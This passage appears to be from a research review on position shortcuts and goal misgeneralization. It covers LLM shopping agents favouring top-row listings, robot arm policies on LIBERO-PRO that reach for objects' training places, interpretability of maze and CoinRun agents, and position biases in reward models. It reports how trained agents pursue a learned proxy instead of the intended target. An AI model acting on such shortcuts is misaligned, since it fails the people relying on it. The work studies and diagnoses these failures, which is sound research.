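Varying everything at once also lets the researchers compare position with other influences. The top row influenced Claude and GPT-4.1 slightly more than an "Overall Pick" badge did, but the badge influenced Gemini over five times as much as the top row did. Allouah and colleagues also calculate that a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price and keep the same chance of a sale with Claude or GPT-4.1, but could charge only 17% more with Gemini. The doubling estimate relies more on the fitted formula than on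 direct observation, since the experiment doubled the price of only about one listing in a hundred.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure such trade-offs directly. They show a model two nearly identical products, one with a sales phrase such as "Recommended by audio experts", and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the product in at least 95% of trials with each of six phrases or framings, so they seemed equally strong. But the price increase needed to bring that share down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. Click rates can hide differences between the effects of place and colour in the same way when an agent almost always or almost never clicks the target.

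A model that always picks the first product looks indifferent between the products when each order is shown equally often, as with GPT-4o's choice between money and a car. Buecheler and colleagues left Llama-3.1-8B out of their comparisons between models because position dominated its choices.

These appear to be standing preferences. A shopping agent could have learned to favour the top row from pages that list the best results first, but it would then probably favour the first column too, and Claude slightly avoids that column. On the same kind of page, the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly preferred the bottom row, while the final version that replaced it clearly preferred the top row. Something in the development of the new version must have changed the preference, but it may not have been where good products appeared in the training data.

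## Moving the object: tests on robot policies

Developers usually train a robot policy by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task a few dozen times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training adjusts the policy until it predicts the person's movements from the images and the written instruction. If a bottle stood in the same spot in every demonstration, the policy can predict the movements as well by memorizing a path to that spot as by looking for the bottle.

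LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for these policies, does little to distinguish policies that recognize an object from those that go by its position. It simulates an arm at a table and has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the arm puts groceries into a basket. Policies train on 50 demonstrations per task and are then tested on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are the same as in training, and that the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. Many policies succeed in over 90% of these tests, but an arm that just repeated its training movements might do as well.

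### Swapped, shifted and missing objects

LIBERO-PRO, which Zhou and colleagues released in October 2025, changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. These categories sometimes overlap. According to *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), the change of object in some tasks consists of two objects swapping positions.

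Zhou and colleagues tested three policies trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. When objects changed places, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time in the Goal suite, whose tasks range from opening a drawer to putting a bowl on a stove. The zeros suggest that repeating the training movements did not work in these layouts, so π0.5 must sometimes have responded to the new positions. But it did worse in the other suites, with scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard of 20% in Spatial, 17% in Object and 8% in LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks.

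These scores come from swaps, in which the target trades places with another object. A separate test moves only the target, by increasing distances. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond about 0.2 units and π0.5 beyond about 0.4, but did not define the unit. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so the limits are about 14 and 28 cm. They also repeated the test with π0.5 and their own policy, RageVLA, running 200 episodes per distance in each direction.

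| Distance moved | π0.5, first direction | π0.5, second direction | RageVLA, first direction | RageVLA, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7.0% | 86.5% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 44.5% | 26.0% |

Half of the episodes at 35 cm are impossible, mostly because the object is out of reach or the basket is no longer on the table. This explains much of RageVLA's drop at that distance, but π0.5 also failed all the possible episodes.

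π0.5 succeeded in 60% of episodes when the object was moved 14 cm. It was not simply replaying a path in those episodes, because a gripper that returned to the old spot would have missed the object. It adjusted less well the farther the object was moved. The success rates do not show whether the arm went to the old spot in the other 40% or reached the object and fumbled it.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the target. With the salad dressing gone, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on air. When a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was "xxx". Zhou and colleagues do not give counts for these examples, and a missing target is a harsh test. None of the demonstrations showed the arm what to do when the object was absent, so even a policy that normally looks for the bottle might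 reach for the usual spot. Moving the target gives better evidence because there is still a correct place for the arm to reach.

### Why the same policies do better on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting and the layout of objects. The ten models it tested scored between 31.6% and 77.1% on changed layouts. π0 scored 70.4%, although it had scored zero on LIBERO-PRO's swaps. *Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 policies on the same benchmark, including π0.5, which was not among the first ten. π0.5 scored 87.0% on changed layouts, but it averages 21% on LIBERO-PRO's swaps.

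One reason for the difference is that LIBERO-Plus counts both adding objects to the table and moving the target as layout changes. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, five of the models did almost as well with the added objects, but success dropped sharply when the target moved. The combined score therefore includes many episodes in which the target was still in its old place.

Distance probably matters too. π0.5 succeeded in over 90% of episodes when the target moved 7 cm, so a benchmark with mostly small shifts will make it look robust. A swap is harder than a shift of the same length because it puts another object the robot could grasp where the target was. A layout score is hard to interpret unless the testers report how far the target moved and what took its place.

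### Position scores since LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO's overall score averages results across all the kinds of change, and a robot arm that repeats its training movements can still do well when only the colours or the wording change. The table gives percentage scores from the leaderboard for earlier policies and from Singh and Kanjilal for the smaller of two versions of RageVLA.

| Policy | Goal, swapped | Spatial, swapped | LIBERO-10, swapped | Object, swapped | Average of swaps | Overall score |
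|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| π0.5 | 38 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 21 | 53 |
| RageVLA | 36 | 53 | 51 | 94 | 59 | 72 |

The overall scores of OpenVLA and π0.5 differ by one point, but after a swap OpenVLA never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded about a fifth of the time.

RageVLA differs from the earlier policies in its training data and in its input. To make the data, Singh and Kanjilal rearranged LIBERO's demonstrations by computer. They placed the objects at random and moved each part of the recorded path along with the object it belonged to. If $T$ stands for a position and orientation in the original scene and $\tilde T$ for one in the new scene, the gripper's new path is

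$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}}=\tilde T_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{gripper}} .$$

In each new demonstration, the gripper's movement relative to the object stays the same. If the bottle moves 20 cm to the left without turning, the approach and grasp also move 20 cm to the left. Singh and Kanjilal replayed the new demonstrations in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task, which left 132,610 for training.

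The policy also receives a list of the objects and their positions from a separate vision system, with a typical error of less than 3 mm. To test whether the policy used the list, Singh and Kanjilal changed it so that each object had another object's position, and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original Object layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A memorized path would have worked in those layouts whatever the list contained, so the policy must have been using it.

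Removing the list had no effect in the original layouts but lowered success on swapped objects from 96.5% to 69%. That is still far above π0.5's 19.5% in the same test, which suggests that the varied demonstrations account for much of the improvement. But RageVLA still had a specially trained view from its wrist camera, and Singh and Kanjilal did not train a version on the original demonstrations, so they cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the input.

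Other gains are harder to attribute to better handling of moved objects. In *Beyond Which*, Zhang and colleagues added information about distance and shape to π0.5 and raised its average score over four kinds of change from 53.3% to 62.2%. Perfect scores for changed appearance and wording would contribute only 50 points to this average, so the new policy must have averaged at least 24% on the other two kinds, moved objects and changed tasks, compared with about 11% for π0.5.

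However, the score for changed tasks depends heavily on which instruction the policy receives. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's usual software can give the policy the old instruction while checking for the new goal. In an independent test that they cite, giving π0.5 the new instruction raised its score on changed tasks from 4% to 26%. With that score and the 27% it got for moved objects in the same test, π0.5 would average about 61%, close to the improved policy's average. Unless both policies received the same instructions, the gain in *Beyond Which* may have little to do with position.

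*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports a similar overall gain for π0, from 36.0% to 40.5%, which could come from any of five kinds of change. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) scores each kind separately, which shows whether a policy has become better at finding moved objects or only at ignoring new colours. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also gives a separate position score. Its policy, BayesVLA, scored 21% on swaps in the Object suite, against 17% for π0.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

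ASPIRE, a different kind of system, does much better on moved objects. It has a large language model write and debug a program for each task, and with its strongest model it nearly always succeeds, according to Singh and Kanjilal. The comparison is rough, because ASPIRE first practises on similar layouts and receives depth measurements and object outlines. Still, the result suggests that most of these tasks are solvable once a system has located the object.

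### A shortcut or a lack of movement skill

When an arm fails on a moved object, it may be a capability failure rather than a position shortcut. For example, the arm might head for the bottle but be unable to grasp it there, because all its demonstrations ended in another part of the table.

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues tested their policy, w²VLA, which receives a map marking the target in the camera image. The vision model that normally draws the map could not recognize LIBERO's crude simulated objects, so they took the exact locations from the simulator. The policy succeeded in 88.6% of the original tasks but only 67.3% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed layouts. Since the marks moved with the targets, they conclude that the policy had trouble adapting its movements to the new locations.

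This conclusion assumes that the policy followed the marks. It also received ordinary image features and the arm's recent positions, so it could have gone to the old place anyway. A test with a moved camera suggests that it depended on the map. The marks were still on the right objects, but points in the image no longer matched the same points on the table, and success fell to 9.8%. OTTER, a policy that used the same vision model without such a map, scored 49.1% in that test.

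Some of the loss on changed layouts may also have come from added objects rather than moved targets. When Tsagkas and colleagues put three to five extra objects in front of a real arm, w²VLA made proper contact with the target in 66.7% of runs, down from 100%. It still chose the right object, but its grasps were imprecise and sometimes closed in mid-air. A gripper closing on air is therefore evidence that the arm returned to the object's old position only if it closes at that position.

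Changing the arm's starting pose while leaving the object in its training place is another way to test movement skill. A policy that had learned the place could still reach it from a new start, but one that had memorized a sequence of movements would miss. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Similarly, the agent in Langosco and colleagues' grid maze got stuck when its starting point changed. The size of the problem is uncertain, because *Beyond Which* reports a much higher 40.8% for π0 and a new pose also changes the camera images. But memorized movements probably also cause some of π0's failures on moved objects.

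Testers can separate most of these cases by recording where the gripper first closes.

| Where the gripper first closes | Likely explanation if the task fails |
|---|---|
| On the moved target | The arm found the target but lacked the skill to finish |
| Just beside the moved target | Imprecise movement |
| At the training place | A position shortcut |
| Somewhere else, or nowhere | Probably a capability failure or confusion with another object |

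*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang et al.) reports how often π0.5 reached the target after objects were swapped in the Object suite. The arm reached the moved target in 22.0% of episodes and completed the task in 16.6%. If every success began with a reach, only 5.4 of the 83.4 failures per 100 episodes happened after the arm had reached the target. For some swaps, the paper also maps where the gripper closed when it wasn't at the target, and most of those closes were at the target's training position. Weak grasping therefore explains few of π0.5's failures here, though these results don't show how much it explains for w²VLA.

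Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that in many episodes the arm returned to the old place even though it could produce the movements to go elsewhere. They changed how π0.5 generates its movements, without retraining it, and raised its reach rate to 52.6% and its success rate to 40.8%. The policy already had the ability to complete those extra tasks, which is what Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization. Failures after a reach also rose from 6% to 20% of all failures, so a lack of movement skill is easier to see once the shortcut is weaker.

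The robot's whole path can matter, as well as where it ends. Xu and colleagues describe runs in which π0.5 starts in the right direction and then drifts away, or switches back and forth between two objects of similar colour. Recording only the gripper's first close would miss both patterns.

### Scenes that give away the instruction

Xu and colleagues explain why demonstrations like LIBERO's invite shortcuts. Let $v$ be the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement. Entropy, written $H$, measures how uncertain something is, and $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction after seeing the image. The instruction reduces uncertainty about the movement by exactly as much as the movement reduces uncertainty about the instruction:

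$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

If the scene always determines the instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and reading the instruction doesn't improve the policy's predictions in training. For example, if a certain arrangement of groceries appears only in demonstrations of picking up the soup, a policy can learn to make the soup movement whenever it sees that arrangement.

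To measure this, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single image. For the ten tasks of LIBERO's Object suite, the remaining entropy was $1.6\times10^{-9}$, compared with more than 2 if the images contained no information about the instruction. The exact figure means little because a classifier can be overconfident, but the task can clearly be guessed from the scene. In Xu and colleagues' own dataset, with 75 instructions and random layouts, the entropy was 0.072, which is much higher but still less than 2% of what it would be if the images were uninformative.

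Fei and colleagues observed the behaviour that this analysis predicts. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did about as well in the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene that had always been paired with a request for the alphabet soup, the models tended to carry out the original task, and success fell almost to zero.

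The same reasoning applies to position. If $p$ is the target's position, knowing it can reduce uncertainty about the movement by at most $H(p\mid\ell)$, the uncertainty about the position that remains once the instruction is known. In LIBERO, each instruction comes with almost the same layout every time, so $H(p\mid\ell)$ is also close to zero. The policy can choose its movement from the instruction alone and needs to see the target only for small corrections. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, this shows that a policy can take a shortcut and still do nearly as well in training, but not that it will take one.

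This may be why BayesVLA improved so little on moved objects. It first learns which movements suit a scene, then learns to choose among them according to the instruction, which makes the instruction harder to ignore. But the LIBERO demonstrations it trains on still have each object in its usual place.

Random layouts change how the models fail. On Xu and colleagues' own dataset, π0 often went for the wrong object, whereas π0.5 usually went for the right one but misaligned its grasp. π0.5's 48% success rate on familiar objects therefore reflects a lack of movement skill more than a position shortcut.

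### Varying the demonstrations

Random layouts are easy to generate in a simulator, but a person has to steer a real arm through every demonstration. Laboratories therefore pool their recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined the largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. It has over a million episodes, but they found little variety within each dataset and little overlap between datasets. A policy can then use the camera angle to identify which dataset a scene resembles and predict where the objects probably are.

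They measure this link between an object's position $u$ and the camera angle $v$ on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large datasets that share no positions or angles,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of the positions and angles within each dataset. If each laboratory uses one position and one angle, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1. If each uses four positions and four angles equally often, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the link falls to one third.

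Even then, the camera angle reveals exactly which four positions are possible. More variety makes the clue less precise but doesn't remove it. The link between angle and position disappears only if both laboratories use the same positions, or the same angles, in the same proportions. Xing and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to vary conditions independently and to make their datasets overlap.

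The researchers also produced a related shortcut on a real arm. They trained π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one angle and demonstrations of another instruction filmed from a second angle. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at the first angle, the arm carried out the first instruction. This shortcut relies on the viewpoint rather than the target's position, but both kinds arise when two things always appear together in training. Altering the existing recordings to make them more varied reduced such shortcuts in simulation and on real robots.

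In Tsagkas and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, 16 demonstrations per task with the objects in varied positions seemed to be enough for π0.5 to find objects in different places. In one scenario, π0.5 learned to rotate a carrot and move a banana back 5 cm. Across four such scenarios, it scored 95.8% on the tasks it had learned.

When told to rotate the banana, π0.5 went to it but usually moved it back instead. The objects' positions had varied in training, but each object had always been paired with the same action. This fits Eulig and colleagues' finding that breaking one misleading connection may not fix another. Tsagkas and colleagues did not train a copy of π0.5 with the objects in fixed places, so their results don't show how much of its success in finding objects came from the varied demonstrations rather than from its earlier training.

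## Looking inside networks for the old place and the real target

If an object is moved and a robot arm still reaches for its old place, that alone doesn't show whether the system has located the object. Researchers can investigate this by reading the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each input, or by changing them and watching what the system does.

### How position gets into a network

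Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process them in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism gives every token a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers usually add position codes. Rotary codes, which many newer models use, rotate some of each token's numbers by an angle that grows with its position, so a comparison of two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

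Models that write text usually also have one-way attention, in which a token collects information only from itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this favours the beginning of the text more strongly with every layer. For example, if three tokens always weight everything available to them equally, the last token contains a third of each after one layer. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but the first token now also makes up half of the second token and a third of the last. The first token's share of the last token therefore rises to 11/18, or 61%, and after a third layer to 79%.

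In general, if $A^{(t)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $t$, the share of input token $j$ in token $i$ is

$$P^{(t)}(i\leftarrow j)=\left(A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(0)}\right)_{ij}.$$

As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 1, whatever the text is about. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't stop it. One-way attention creates an order even without a position code, which may explain how one of Yu and colleagues' search models could follow the training place without having one.

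The proof covers a simplified network without residual connections. In a real transformer, each layer adds its result to what a token already contained, so the token keeps part of its own content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes these connections and finds that the first token need not dominate, however deep the network is. One-way attention, residual connections and position codes have opposing effects, and together they often produce a U-shaped pattern of influence, lowest in the middle of the text. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the theory's estimates of each token's influence had about 85% less error than estimates that ignored residual connections.

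A model's design could therefore make it consistently favor the beginning and end of a text, whatever its training data. Design is a weaker explanation for preferences for particular answer letters, because Zheng and colleagues found that these differ even between models of the same family.

Convolutional networks usually have no position codes, but they can get position from the edges of the picture. Most designs surround the picture with a border of zeros, which changes the filters' output near the edge, and in a deep network this difference spreads inwards. The networks that play CoinRun and the maze game also end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each location, so these networks can easily treat the top right of the screen differently from the bottom left.

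### A maze agent that tracks the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the upper right.

They first studied its behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so describing it as an agent that goes to the corner is too simple. Three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The most useful was the distance from the cheese to the top right corner, without which accuracy fell to 75.9%. The other two measured how far the cheese was from the fork, in steps and in a straight line, and leaving out either one lowered accuracy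 by less than a percentage point.

Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the mouse, since only the number of steps should matter to an ideal agent. This is their least secure finding about behaviour, because the effect was absent or reversed in four of the 13 networks they compared, each trained with a different size of cheese region. By contrast, all 13 were less likely to get the cheese when it was far from the corner.

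About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the picture of the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found eleven channels with high values where the cheese was. To check that the network used them, they ran it on one maze but replaced the eleven channels with values recorded in another. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

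The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's location. If they acted only through location, the second figure would be close to zero. Another test, which averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the channels changed move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese locations differed and 0.88% when they matched. Most squares are not forks, which probably diluted the difference.

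Changing a single one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to redirect the mouse. When Mini and colleagues set one point in one cheese channel to a high value, the mouse often walked to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect by the average probability of each correct step on the direct path to the target:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

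where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$, and $t$ is the number of steps. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are not success rates. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it could recover from a wrong move. Real cheese attracted the mouse more than either edit did, so other parts of the network must also track it.

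The edits worked best for targets near the route from the mouse's starting point to the top right corner. When the target was far from this route, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. But at every distance from the route, the edits made the mouse more likely to reach the target than it was with the unedited network. Even without the edits, the mouse was less likely to go to places far from the route, as one would expect if a pull towards the cheese competes with a pull towards the corner.

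The researchers also changed all the channels at once. Their "cheese vector" is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and the mouse often acted as if the cheese weren't there. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place, so the vector seems to encode a location rather than a general interest in cheese. They built a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose open path extended further towards the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for that corner.

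Each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it seek the corner less. Mini and colleagues had found part of the network's representation of the real target, but no way to stop the mouse from seeking the old place, which would have been more useful.

The results suggest that when the mouse is heading for the corner, its network usually still contains the cheese's location. A more direct test would be to compare the cheese channels in mazes where the mouse finds the cheese with those in mazes where it doesn't.

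### A CoinRun agent that may not register the coin

An agent that notices a coin in an unusual place could ask for help before running past it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave this option to an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and tested on levels where the coin had been moved. When the agent asked for help, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins chose the next move.

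In the first version, the agent asked when it was unsure which move to make. Five measures of uncertainty worked about equally well, and with each one the agent collected more coins than it did alone. But it asked mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin, so it had usually made the mistake before it asked.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in training. It was only slightly better than the uncertainty measures on the screen images. It worked better on the agent's activations, taken just before the output, but they found no link between its requests for help and the appearance of the coin. Asking for help at random moments beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the detector, probably because random requests often came early in the level, when the helper could still steer the agent to the coin.

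To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to ask, this time on levels with moved coins. The one given the screen images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the first agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges. They conclude that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all.

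They may be right, but the evidence is indirect. Many of the coins were on ledges, so asking near ledges was a good strategy that didn't require detecting the coin. The second network may have learned this shortcut and left information about the coin unused. It had little to gain from using that information, because the ledge strategy already got more coins than the helper did when playing alone. The activations also came from one late layer, and an earlier layer could register the coin without passing the information on. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer would be a better test.

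The conclusion does fit the earlier results of Langosco and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, in which seeing the coin had little effect on the agents' behavior.

Training may explain why the mouse kept track of its target and the CoinRun agent apparently did not. The mouse had to find the cheese within a small region, whereas the coin never moved relative to the end of the level, so noticing it earned no extra reward. Mini and colleagues support this with their finding that the two mice trained with cheese in regions only one and two squares wide never pursued it outside the upper right corner area. If those two networks also lack cheese channels, a little variation in the target's position during training may be what makes a network represent it.

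### Robot arms that locate the object and reach for its old place

Robot policies can fail in both of these ways on the same tasks. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues compared six policies on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, the target swapped places with another object. In the other, the objects stayed in place, but the instruction named a different object from the one usually requested in that scene.

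The second test separates two shortcuts. A policy with a scene shortcut goes to the scene's usual target whatever the instruction, while one with an instruction shortcut goes to where the newly requested object stood in the demonstrations for that object, even though it is somewhere else in this scene. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Policy | Swap: training place | Swap: moved target | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training place |
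|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

After a swap, the first five policies look the same, but the new requests show that three follow the scene and two follow the instruction. Xu and colleagues' argument about uninformative demonstrations applies to both behaviors.

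Only π0.5 reached the moved target. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of an object's name to each part of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new place rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine moved objects, its attention to the named object averaged 6.4 times the image average, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times for the four other policies they measured. π0 and π0.5 started from the same vision-language model and later trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. The difference between them predated the LIBERO training, so it must have arisen during their earlier training on robot data.

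π0.5 could thus match the name to the moved object, but its arm still usually went to the training place. Either the network didn't use the object's location to choose its movements, or something else outweighed it.

Information from the instruction can reach the action tokens, which produce the movement, by two routes. On what the researchers call the grounding pathway, it passes into the image tokens, and the action tokens then draw on those. On the direct pathway, it goes straight from the instruction to the action tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn without changing the image or the instruction. Each row of the table covers 200 episodes with swapped objects.

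| Pathway blocked | Closed on moved target | Closed at training place | Closed at the other usual place | Closed elsewhere | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

In training, the targets in these tasks always stood in one of two places. In two of the five tasks, the swap moved the target from one of these to the other, the "other usual place". The arm could hit the target there just by going to a place it had learned in training, so the researchers did not count those hits as reaches. This is why the arm could complete 81 tasks with only 64 counted reaches. With those hits included, blocking the grounding pathway reduced reaches from 43 to 6, and blocking the direct pathway raised them to 104.

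Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 had been using the object's location. Blocking the direct pathway increased them, which shows that this pathway had been pulling the arm back to the training place. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches normally, none with the grounding pathway blocked and 71 with the direct pathway blocked.

In the last row, both routes are blocked and the instruction can no longer affect the movement, but the gripper still closed at one of the two usual places in 160 of 200 episodes. Part of this tendency must therefore come from the image or from what the policy learned about all the tasks together.

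In another experiment, the researchers sent the right instruction through the image tokens and the instruction for a different object through the direct pathway. When the target was the orange juice, the arm went to where the other object had been in training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when the direct pathway carried the right instruction or nothing. This is good evidence that the pathway can link an instruction to a particular place.

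None of this shows up when the objects are in their usual places. There, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked.

### Turning the diagnosis into a repair

π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. At each step, the network predicts a correction $v$. Zhang and colleagues compute this correction normally and with each pathway blocked, then use the differences to estimate what each pathway contributes:

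$$v_g=v-v_{\text{grounding blocked}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{direct blocked}},\qquad \tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d .$$

The new correction $\tilde v$ amplifies the grounding pathway's contribution and removes the direct pathway's. To do this, the method blocks the grounding pathway more narrowly, hiding only the objects' names from the main camera's image tokens. It needs no information about where the target is.

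This change raised success on the swapped Object tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%, but the researchers had used some of the test episodes to choose the factor of 5. A safer estimate comes from episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the ones used for that choice. On those, success doubled from 13.9% to 28.2%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

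An earlier method called CAG strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. It left success on the swapped objects almost unchanged, at 16.4%. With CAG, the policy reached the alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter now in the soup's old place. Strengthening the effect of instructions can therefore strengthen a position shortcut if the policy has learned to get the place from the instruction.

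The new method also failed where it should if the explanation is correct. π0.5's attention did not single out the barbecue sauce by name, and the method added no reaches for it in the swap test. The method produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no completed tasks when applied to π0, whose attention doesn't follow moved objects.

Distance was another limit. In a separate test with targets moved more than 30 cm, the method raised how often the arm reached the target from 24% to 50%. Using the true direction instead of the method's estimate raised this to 81%, but the arm completed only 18% of the tasks. Getting π0.5 to the right place is not enough at these distances, because it often can't finish the task there.

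All these experiments used one type of arm in simulation, and the researchers blocked pathways in only two policies. The direct pathway is also not completely separate from vision, because the instruction tokens take in information from the image before the action tokens use them.

### Position directions in reward models

A reward model's position bias can influence language models trained on its scores. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models by moving the right answer through positions A to D. DeBERTa, an older model, strongly favoured the last option, while the other four preferred the first option to the last.

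The study then looked for position in the activations of each model's final layer. Its probe is the difference between two averages, scaled to length 1. For position A, for example, one average covers responses that choose the option at A, and the other covers responses that choose a different position. If $p$ is this direction and $h$ is the model's activation for an answer, removing the direction gives

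$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p .$$

For multiple-choice questions, the study removed the directions for all four positions. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions, in percentage points, before and after their removal.

| Reward model | Maths, before | Maths, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
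| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The removal helped DeBERTa a lot, two other models a little, and the remaining two hardly at all. It had little effect on general quality, with average accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing the position directions probably made DeBERTa equally bad at every position, rather than revealing correct answers that position had been overriding. In a separate test on maths problems, it chose a correct solution over an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Equal accuracy at every position is only useful if the model can also tell right answers from wrong ones.

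In the multiple-choice format, the responses include the answer's letter, so the directions could represent the letter as well as the slot. The study also tested options listed in a sentence without letters, where a bias can't be a preference for a letter. In that format, removing a direction for "first or last" cut the gap between the two positions on maths problems from 37.2 to 8.7 points for DeBERTa and from 24.3 to 19.1 points for Skywork-Llama-8B. The experiment doesn't show whether these biases came from the position of good answers in the training data.

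### What attention maps, probes and interventions can prove

A network can go to the wrong place whether or not it has a usable record of the right one. The table compares the cases and lists π0 and π0.5 separately because they differ on this point.

| System | Does it represent the real target? | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|
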